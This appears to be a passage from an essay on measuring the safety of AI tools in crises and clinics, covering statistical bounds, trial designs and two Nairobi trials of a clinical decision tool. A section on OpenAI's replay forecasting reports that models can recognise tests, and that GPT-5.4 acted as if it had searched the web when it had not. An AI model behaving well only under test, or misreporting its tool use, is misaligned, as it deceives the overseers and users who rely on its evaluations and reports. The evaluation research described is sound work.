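Vulnerability is also hard to use as a threshold. Everyone in a camp is vulnerable in some way, so a rule based on vulnerability alone would require committee review of even trivial changes, such as a new font. The Common Rule's minimal-risk standard could allow too much, because it compares a study's risks with those of "daily life" without specifying whose. A dangerous experiment could look acceptable when compared with daily life under shelling. A committee would do better to compare the study's risks with those of daily life in a safe place, and to ask whether a person's dependence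 on the agency makes the tool harder to refuse or its mistakes harder to escape.

An agency's purpose would still affect some of its duties. A family that loses its cash payment because of a model's mistake should be able to appeal whether or not anyone was running a study. But only an agency that sets out to learn, or later offers the results as evidence, owes people a design that can answer the question and a report of what it found. It makes sense to base the requirement for outside review on a deployment's risk, and then use its purpose to determine what else the reviewer should check.

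## What field data can show about safety

Suppose an agency sets out to learn whether its tool is safe. It offers a chatbot to people in several camps, who ask about clinics, food distributions and asylum deadlines. After three months, 3,000 people have used it once each. Staff have recorded no serious harm, such as a missed deadline or a sick child taken to a clinic that had closed. The agency would like to tell its donors that the chatbot is safe, but for that it has to be confident of six things:

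1. Staff would have found out if the chatbot had seriously harmed someone.
2. The people staff lost touch with fared no worse than the rest.
3. The chatbot's answers will stay as good as the ones people received, even if staff stop correcting them.
4. Enough people used it for a worrying rate of harm to show up.
5. People would have come to at least as much harm without it.
6. Nothing else that changed in those three months explains the result.

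Points 1 to 4 are about how often the chatbot does harm. Points 5 and 6 are about whether people are better off with it, since a chatbot that sometimes does harm may still be safer than a crowded help desk.

### What a record of no harm proves

If each use has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the uses are independent of one another, the chance of n uses passing without harm is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a run of 3,000 harmless uses even less likely, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot seriously harms at most 0.1% of users. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula for this upper bound:

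p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 people the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Even with a bound of 0.1%, the pilot's results are consistent with serious harm to as many as 200 people if the service grows to 200,000 users.

The formula also assumes that staff noticed every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. If staff notice only a share s of harms, the probability that a use leads to a recorded harm is p × s, and the bound rises to 3/(n × s). If they notice one harm in five, the bound is 3/(3,000 × 0.2), or 0.5%, so there could be as many as 1,000 serious harms among the 200,000 users.

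A fifth may be optimistic if staff rely on complaints to find errors. In the Central African Republic, Ground Truth Solutions (2021), which surveys people receiving aid, found that only 26% knew how to give feedback or complain, and that 36% of those who had complained got a response. The group's *Listening is Not Enough* (2022) reports that people often avoid feedback channels because they doubt that anyone will act. A refugee who misses a deadline may also never learn that the chatbot gave her the wrong date.

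Doctors under-report harm too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found that voluntary reporting systems miss up to 94% of drug reactions. At that rate, s is 0.06 and the agency's bound would be 1.7%. Even life-threatening reactions often go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme.

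*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators tell drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Aid agencies already apply the same caution to reports of abuse. The SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (2026), which pools reports of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment in the aid sector, warns that the 145 incidents its members reported in six months don't show how common abuse is.

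The agency can do much better by asking users about harm. If staff phone 600 users chosen at random, reach them all and find no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.5%. If staff don't ask and notice only a fifth of harms, they need 3,000 users with no harm noticed to reach the same bound.

The conversations may also not be independent. If the 3,000 conversations came from 300 people who each asked about the same deadline ten times, the agency would learn little more from them than from 300 independent conversations, and the bound would be nearer 1%. Errors in a shared source are worse. A wrong address in the chatbot's list of clinics may hurt nobody for months, then mislead everyone who asks for it on the day an outbreak begins.

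### Missing people and corrected errors

Staff rarely reach everyone they try to phone. Suppose the chatbot seriously harmed 12 of its 3,000 users. Staff reach 2,400 of them, but nine of the 12 are among the missing 600, because people who lose an asylum claim often move or change phones. Staff then count three harms in 2,400 people, a rate of 0.13%, when the true rate is 0.4%. A larger pilot with the same gap would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be too low.

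Gaps in field data can distort a system's forecasts as well as evaluations of it. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes crisis forecasts that sometimes rated a region's risk too low because little information came out of it. In several cases, these were also the regions where people were most vulnerable. Analysts learned to flag regions with weak data for closer review. Utkar works for Omdena, an AI developer with little reason to exaggerate this fault.

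Staff who correct errors protect people but make the chatbot look better than it is. Suppose reviewers in the invented camps check every answer, as in the Signpost pilot, and catch 39 of the 40 dangerous ones. The agency then records one dangerous answer in 3,000, which is the error rate of the chatbot and its reviewers together. If the agency later drops the reviewers, it should expect 40 times as many dangerous answers to reach people. To estimate the chatbot's own error rate, the agency has to log every correction and count it as an error.

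### Predictions that change the outcome

When staff act on a crisis tool's predictions, their actions can make those predictions come true. Suppose a clinic is treating 100 severely malnourished children, and a model marks 20 of them as unlikely to survive. With the usual care, 8 of those 20 would die, as would 8 of the other 80. But the staff trust the model and move nurses from the 20 to the 80, and as a result 16 of the 20 die and 6 of the 80. Total deaths are 22 instead of 16, yet the model looks more accurate because 80% of the children it marked died instead of 40%.

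*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) works out mathematically which models can cause harm by making their own predictions come true. It points out that current guidelines for medical prediction models call for checking only whether a model ranks patients correctly and whether its percentages match what happens. The model in the clinic could pass both checks.

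If a famine forecast leads an agency to deliver food in time to prevent the famine, the forecast counts as a false alarm. A fall in accuracy after launch can therefore be a sign that a tool is helping. To find out whether it is, the agency has to compare what happens to people with and without the tool.

### What would have happened anyway

A fall in harm after a chatbot is introduced does not show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose 0.4% of people looking for help in the camps came to serious harm in the three months before the chatbot was introduced, and 0.3% in the three months after. If a legal charity also opened an office that spring and the fighting moved away, those changes could explain the fall. If the rate in a nearby camp without the chatbot fell from 0.4% to 0.2% over the same period, the chatbot may even have slowed an improvement that was already under way. Agencies are especially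 prone to crediting new tools wrongly because they tend to introduce them when a crisis is at its worst, after which things often improve anyway.

A crisis can also end before a study has enough cases to answer its question. Camacho, Eggo and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the probability of demonstrating vaccine efficacy in the declining Ebola epidemic*, simulated a vaccine trial with 100,000 participants in one prefecture of Guinea. A trial starting after 1 August had less than a 5% chance of recording enough cases to show whether the vaccine worked. Similarly, if a chatbot does no harm during a quiet spell, the agency using it has little evidence that it is safe, because few people needed urgent advice.

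### How many people a comparison needs

A control group solves the problem of what would have happened anyway, but serious harms are rare, so the groups have to be very large. To compare two harm rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, at 80%. If 0.4% of people without the chatbot come to serious harm and the chatbot cuts this to 0.3%, the study needs 7.84 × 0.006975 ÷ 0.000001, or about 55,000 people per group.

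Unrecorded harms increase the number of people the study needs. If staff notice a fifth of harms in both groups, the recorded rates are 0.08% and 0.06%, and the study needs about 275,000 people per group. The problem is worse if staff notice a larger share of harms in one group than in the other. Suppose chatbot users have a button for reporting problems, so staff hear of half the harms in that group but only a fifth in the other. The recorded rates are then 0.15% with the chatbot and 0.08% without it, so the chatbot looks almost twice as dangerous even though it is safer.

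Smaller studies can still answer useful questions. A study with fewer than 6,000 people per group could show whether a chatbot doubled the rate of serious harm from 0.4% to 0.8%. An agency can also measure a more common outcome, such as how many people go to the wrong office. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 people per group. This is indirect evidence about safety, because most people who go to the wrong office lose an afternoon but suffer no lasting harm.

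Often the agency can't assign individuals at random, because neighbours share phones and pass on advice. It then has to randomise whole camps or clinics, which multiplies the number of people it needs by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people studied at each site and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people at the same site. With 1,000 users per site and a correlation of 0.001, the factor is about 2, so the study needs 110,000 people per group, spread over 110 sites. With a correlation of 0.01, it needs 600,000 per group. At that correlation, a camp of any size gives no more information than 100 unrelated people would.

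Kahn, Rid and colleagues (2018) write in *Choices in vaccine trial design in epidemics of emerging infections* that the penalty can be especially large when cases cluster in space and time. Harm in a war often clusters like this, because one closed road or one night of shelling affects everybody nearby.

*EBOVAC-Salone* describes how planners briefly considered a vaccine trial that would randomise 80,000 individuals at the peak of the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. In January 2015 they redesigned it to randomise groups, with about 800,000 participants. Statistics, ethical objections and field conditions all contributed to the change.

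### Designs that can work in an emergency

Few agencies could run a study of that size. The designs within their reach differ in what they can show:

| Design | What the agency compares | What it can establish | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Harm before launch and after it | A sudden, large change, if little else changed | Everything else that happened in the same period |
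| Staggered roll-out | Sites that have the tool and sites still waiting | Whether the tool caused a change, if chance decides the order | A crisis that eases before the last sites start |
| Randomising by staff or site | Staff or sites with the tool and others without it | Whether the tool caused a change, together with its training and supervision | Too few sites, or staff who share the tool's advice |
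| Shadow mode | The tool's unseen output and the correct answer | How often the tool errs on live cases | Nothing about what people would do with its output |

Before-and-after comparisons cost little, and they can be enough to detect harms as quick and obvious as reactions to plasma transfusions. An agency can strengthen the comparison by also tracking, over the same months, a nearby camp that does not use the tool.

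**Staggered roll-out** appeals to agencies because every site eventually gets the tool, and few agencies could launch everywhere at once. The Becker Friedman Institute describes a staggered trial of disaster aid that randomly assigned villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive cash within days of a flood or at the usual later time. The Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea similarly delayed the vaccine for some groups of contacts. Its protocol, *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), adds that such a trial can pause when an outbreak ends and resume in the next one.

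A staggered trial may, however, lack statistical power. *Novel Ordered Stepped-Wedge Cluster Trial Designs for Detecting Ebola Vaccine Efficacy* reports simulations of a trial that would have introduced a vaccine across Sierra Leone in steps. The standard design had a 14% to 32% chance of detecting the effect of a vaccine that was 90% effective. Ordering the sites by risk raised this chance to between 67% and 91%. An agency could likewise launch its chatbot first where it expects the most need, but without a random order, other differences between sites would be more likely to bias the results.

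Randomising by staff means giving the tool to some nurses or caseworkers and not to others in the same building. Both groups then face the same shelling and shortages, though staff who have the tool may share its output with colleagues who don't. Researchers have tested one clinical tool twice in Nairobi, so trials of AI in poor clinics are feasible.

Randomising by site avoids the problem of colleagues talking to each other. The largest example for an AI warning system comes from Bihar, an Indian state that floods almost every monsoon. Google's system forecasts floods and sends alerts to Android phones, but only about one person in five used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a trial, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*,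 covering 319 local councils. In 160 of them, trained volunteers spread each alert by loudspeaker, by phone and from door to door. The other 159 received only the phone alerts.

The researchers planned to survey about 20 households in each council instead of hundreds in a few, which keeps the design effect small. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) reports encouraging early results. In 2023, households in councils with volunteers were 71% more likely to receive an alert and spent about a third less on treating illness. IDinsight, which ran that year's survey, reached about 79% of the households in the sample, a good response rate given that its surveyors sometimes had to travel by boat. However, the families whom the floods hit hardest may be over-represented among the households it did not reach.

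The trial is good evidence that volunteers help, but much weaker evidence about the AI's safety, because both groups depended on the same forecasts. If Google's system missed a flood, neither group received a warning from it, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the miss. To measure missed floods, researchers would have to check the forecasts against where flooding occurred, or compare Google's alerts with an older warning system.

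**Shadow mode** can measure such errors directly, without exposing anyone to them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which software read patients' X-rays but radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see its findings. Reviewers examined the output afterwards. Because nobody's care changed, the hospitals could approve the work as a service evaluation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live cases also include the mix of patients and variations in equipment that old data may lack.

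In the camps, a human adviser could answer each question while the chatbot's answer was saved for experts to check. That would reveal the chatbot's errors but not their effects on people. *AI as an intervention* recommends using such silent trials to learn how a model behaves and randomised trials to learn how it affects patients.

Experts who speak the right language are scarce, so the agency may be able to check only a few dozen answers. It will be tempted to look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem clear. With an ordinary significance test, anyone who keeps looking will eventually find a "significant" fault in a chatbot that has none. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows for repeated checks by treating the audit as a series of bets.

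Suppose the developer promises that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers in Dari are correct, and the auditor suspects the figure is closer to 70%. She starts with one imaginary coin and bets all her money on each answer. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.3/0.1, so it triples. A correct one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, so she loses a little over a fifth. If the developer's promise is true, her chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%, whenever she stops. Four wrong answers in the first nine would take her to 23 coins, enough to reject the promise.

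If the auditor never reaches 20 coins, she has not shown that the chatbot is safe. Zhou and colleagues stress that passing a small, targeted test doesn't certify a system, because she may have looked in the wrong places.

### Replaying old conversations

Shadow mode has to run alongside a live service. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports OpenAI's trial of a method that needs only records of past conversations. Engineers take real conversations between users and an older model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades these replies, which no user sees, for bad behaviour.

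The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Across this and earlier models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a prediction with that error would be 15 or about 7.

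The method also reduces the problem that models often recognise ordinary tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, the model classed almost all of the traditional test material as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. There is therefore little sign that it could tell replayed conversations from real use.

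The research paper's claims are more cautious than the announcement's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replaying gave a closer forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The team revised its forecasts after the model's release, but before any member had looked at the outcomes.

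One forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can fix. Without those differences, they estimate, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

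Measuring rare behaviours is a harder problem. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that handled two million messages a month could do something dangerous nearly ten times a month, and the behaviour would still be too rare to meet that threshold.

### What a new crisis changes

The forecasts also assume that people will keep asking roughly the same things. OpenAI acknowledges that a world event can break this assumption, and a new crisis is an extreme case. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks how to evacuate, and the model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to those messages. That is one dangerous reply in 200,000 messages, which is about the lowest rate that replaying can detect. Then an earthquake strikes, and one message in ten asks how to evacuate. The model hasn't changed, but one reply in 200 is now dangerous,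 a thousand times the earlier rate.

An agency can prepare for a change in what people ask about. It could replay several thousand messages about evacuation, measure the 5% directly, and calculate the overall rate for any mix of questions it thinks likely. It could then block the chatbot from discussing evacuation until the advice improves. Old messages are less useful when the correct answers have changed. For example, a reply that sends people over a bridge becomes wrong if the bridge collapses.

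Aid agencies would also struggle to use OpenAI's own figures. The study left out business customers and traffic from outside software that connects to the model, which is how many organisations run their own chatbots. Outsiders usually can't repeat the study either, because the private conversations it depends on generally stay with the developer, as OpenAI says. As a substitute, the company replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They are still informative, but conversations between volunteers and a free chatbot are a poor guide to what people will ask after an earthquake. An agency's own records from an earlier emergency would probably be better, if the people in them had agreed to that use.

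Even a perfect forecast would cover only what the model writes. The agency can learn only after launch whether a family follows the advice and what happens to them on the road. It could open the service at a few randomly chosen sites and phone 300 users from those sites every week. If staff reached everyone and found no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 1% after the first week and 0.25% after the fourth. If the front line moved in the fifth week, the agency would have to start counting again, because the 1,200 calls would reflect conditions that no longer existed.

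## One clinical tool tested twice in Nairobi

The closest available test of these designs took place outside a war zone. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during a visit. Researchers studied the tool twice between January and July 2025, using different methods, and the results look contradictory.

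Penda's clinics face some of the pressures of a crisis. Many patients come from informal settlements, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

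But the setting is low-income primary care, not an emergency, and the clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records. The second study also excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or urgent referral, was too impaired to consent, or could not be phoned afterwards. In a crisis, many patients would be in one of those groups.

### What an audit of 100 cases missed

AI Consult sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays the model's comments. In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get comments. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background at each main step of a visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concern, and yellow comes with advice that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing,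 but the clinician still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety check that gave Penda the confidence to go further. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version, found that 99 had enough notes to judge, and rated none of the outputs in those cases harmful. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3% of cases.

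On January 30, 2025, Penda switched on the second version for half its clinicians and advertised for doctors to review the first version more thoroughly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Health*) reports the review's results. The doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged that the tool had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. In 67 of those visits, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes.

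If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8% by the quality team's standards, the team would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99 cases. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the two groups of reviewers probably meant different things by "harmful".

The higher figure has its own weaknesses. One doctor contributed 10 of the 37 concerns rated "major", and a later audit found that many of the 37 were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as when the tool endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen.

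This may help explain why clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones, the study's most alarming result. A clinician who has already written a bad prescription can "follow" advice that endorses it by doing nothing, but she has to change the prescription to follow good advice. The tool's advice changed nothing in the notes in 62% of visits. Inertia could produce much of the gap, but the result is still worrying for an agency that relies on staff to catch the software's mistakes.

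The review had no control group. An ethics committee waived consent because the researchers used old records without names. Penda's quality team checked what happened to patients after the harmful recommendations and found no resulting injuries.

### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

In the study that Korom and colleagues published in July 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the second version. The study ran until April 18. Its headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who judged the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI.

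Those 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month to get used to it, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

By the published figures, the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The UCSF commentary *AI-based clinical support in the real world* praises the study's realism but warns that an unusually high starting error rate and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the results.

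The 57% also looks odd given what patients reported. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce. So most of the treatment errors cannot have kept people ill for long. Some matter in other ways, since an unnecessary antibiotic promotes resistant bacteria even if the patient recovers. But a 13% fall in treatment errors doesn't mean 13% fewer patients were harmed. Penda had these reports for only 38.5% of patients, and Korom and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

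Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement tends to make a real effect look smaller, so it can't explain the improvement.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with about 490 for those without it. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where a rater can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it but didn't record it.

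The improvement also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues, and arranged coaching. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed around 40% in the other group, where the software ran in shadow mode. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching should expect a smaller improvement. It should also allow for longer visits, since the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

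The study included only patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, as they had for 78% of eligible visits. Korom and colleagues say this form covers research on patients' data and follow-up calls. The ethics committee required no further consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway as quality improvement and the researchers would only analyse routine data. That is a reasonable basis for using the records, but it gave patients no say over the tool. Those who refused to sign were left out of the analysis but could still see a clinician whom the AI was advising.

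### Two deaths and the hidden alerts

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the other group. Each group had one death.

The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software generated several red alerts that recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

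In the other group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died. The software logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see the alerts.

Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and report no case in which its advice actively caused harm. OpenAI's announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), repeats the second finding but doesn't mention the deaths. The finding may well be true of the 12 reports, but staff chose which incidents to report, and voluntary reporting systems miss most harm. It also covers only harm from bad advice, and clinicians who rely on a warning can harm a patient when it fails to appear.

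The young adult's death suggests that shadow mode can put patients at risk. The clinic's computers held a warning that might have saved the patient, but the study's design kept it hidden. In Penda's defence, it was running the comparison to find out whether such warnings were worth showing. Nearly half the visits in that group began with a red alert, so an alert alone did not mean a patient was likely to die. But researchers could agree beforehand on a few signs, such as low oxygen or chest pain with a racing heart, that a doctor would always see and act on in both groups. The comparison would then slightly understate the tool's benefit, which seems acceptable.

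### The second study: no clear difference for patients

The second study began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) published it in Nature Medicine as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They again randomised clinicians but changed almost everything else.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
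| Patients' consent | General form covering data and phone calls | Written consent, after staff explained that AI would assist clinicians |
| Main measure | Doctors' ratings of the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Patients with follow-up data | 38.5% | 99% |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, rankings and recognition | Nothing extra |
| Funding | OpenAI, which joined in the analysis | Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study |

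Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research staff phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. An independent board monitored safety and could recommend stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit, so the ethics committee and this board provided most of the outside scrutiny.

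Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in those odds to an 8% increase.

The raw percentages favour the control group, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. The paper doesn't explain this. A likely reason is that chance spread the two groups very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse whatever the tool's effect.

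Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic and worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. In the Nairobi trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

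The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it still doesn't show that the tool works. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The control group's rate was 2%, as they had expected, so the trial could test for a halving, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The first study may also have made the tool's effect harder to detect in the second. Clinicians who had used AI Consult in the spring had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of their visits that began with a red alert had fallen from 45% to 35%. If the researchers reassigned clinicians in April, many in the new control group had already used the tool for weeks, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

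### Two meanings of "safe"

In the paper's abstract, Agweyu and colleagues conclude from two sets of results that AI assistance "was safe". Later in the paper, they warn that the lack of observed differences "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

The first is a review of the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so; 40 neutral; 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate; and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. These are good results for a general-purpose model, but Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day. If a third of visits produced a red alert, clinicians would receive about 15 alerts a day from the last two categories. Because the panel looked only at red alerts in this part of the review, it could not count the dangerous cases in which the software had shown green.

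Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Because so few of the alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to act on sound advice.

Across the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died. Independent reviewers found that clinicians had managed these cases properly and that the tool had caused none of them. Among patients in the main analysis, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a 70% fall to almost a doubling.

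The word "safe" in the trial's abstract therefore means that reviewers looked for harm from the tool and found none. Many readers will take it to mean that the tool does not increase patients' risk, which the trial could not show. To show that, researchers choose in advance the largest increase in harm they would accept, such as one extra death or hospital stay per 1,000 patients, and enrol enough people to rule out anything larger. This trial set no such limit, even though *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan by the trial's nonprofit sponsor, PATH, had listed safe support for health workers among the things PATH hoped to learn about.

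The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the conclusion without the warning. In it, one of the researchers says the study shows that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". An aid agency that read only the release could easily think the question was settled.

### Better notes and unchanged outcomes

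Both Nairobi studies found better notes when clinicians used the tool, but neither found a clear difference in how patients fared, so the studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. In the second study, the panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred those written with the tool. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

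The notes are a process measure, which records what clinicians did or wrote, while treatment failure is an outcome measure, which records what happened to the patient. Researchers like process measures because every visit yields one, whereas only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. But a better process helps patients only if the notes reflect the care they received, the errors it prevents matter, and patients can follow the plan.

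There are signs that the notes improved more than the care did. Researchers found no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers may have missed modest improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents the AI cost, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

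A trial of a different tool in Kano, Nigeria, tested this gap directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) asked community health workers to examine 660 patients, write a care plan for each, and revise it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor at the clinic then re-examined each patient and provided the actual treatment, so no patient depended on the AI's advice. Afterwards the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one had been revised.

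The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection showed no significant increase in the number of cases found. Abaluck and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads only the notes can judge whether they are consistent, but can't know what the health worker overlooked or left out. They criticise the first Nairobi study for the same reason. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

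The Kano study shows that expert ratings of notes can improve while care hardly changes, so an agency that has only such ratings cannot tell whether care has improved too. The study used a prototype and less-trained staff, so it doesn't prove that Penda's notes improved without better care.

Outcomes can also mislead. In the first Nairobi study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Some patients probably left because they had wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one. Judging care by how many patients sought more of it elsewhere would have made inappropriate prescribing look better.

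Fourteen days is also too short to reveal some benefits. Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might well have recovered from his cold within two weeks and been counted as a success.

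Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon, warned against "premature celebration" of the first study's headline figures in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), three months before the trial came out. His warning still applies after the trial. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000.

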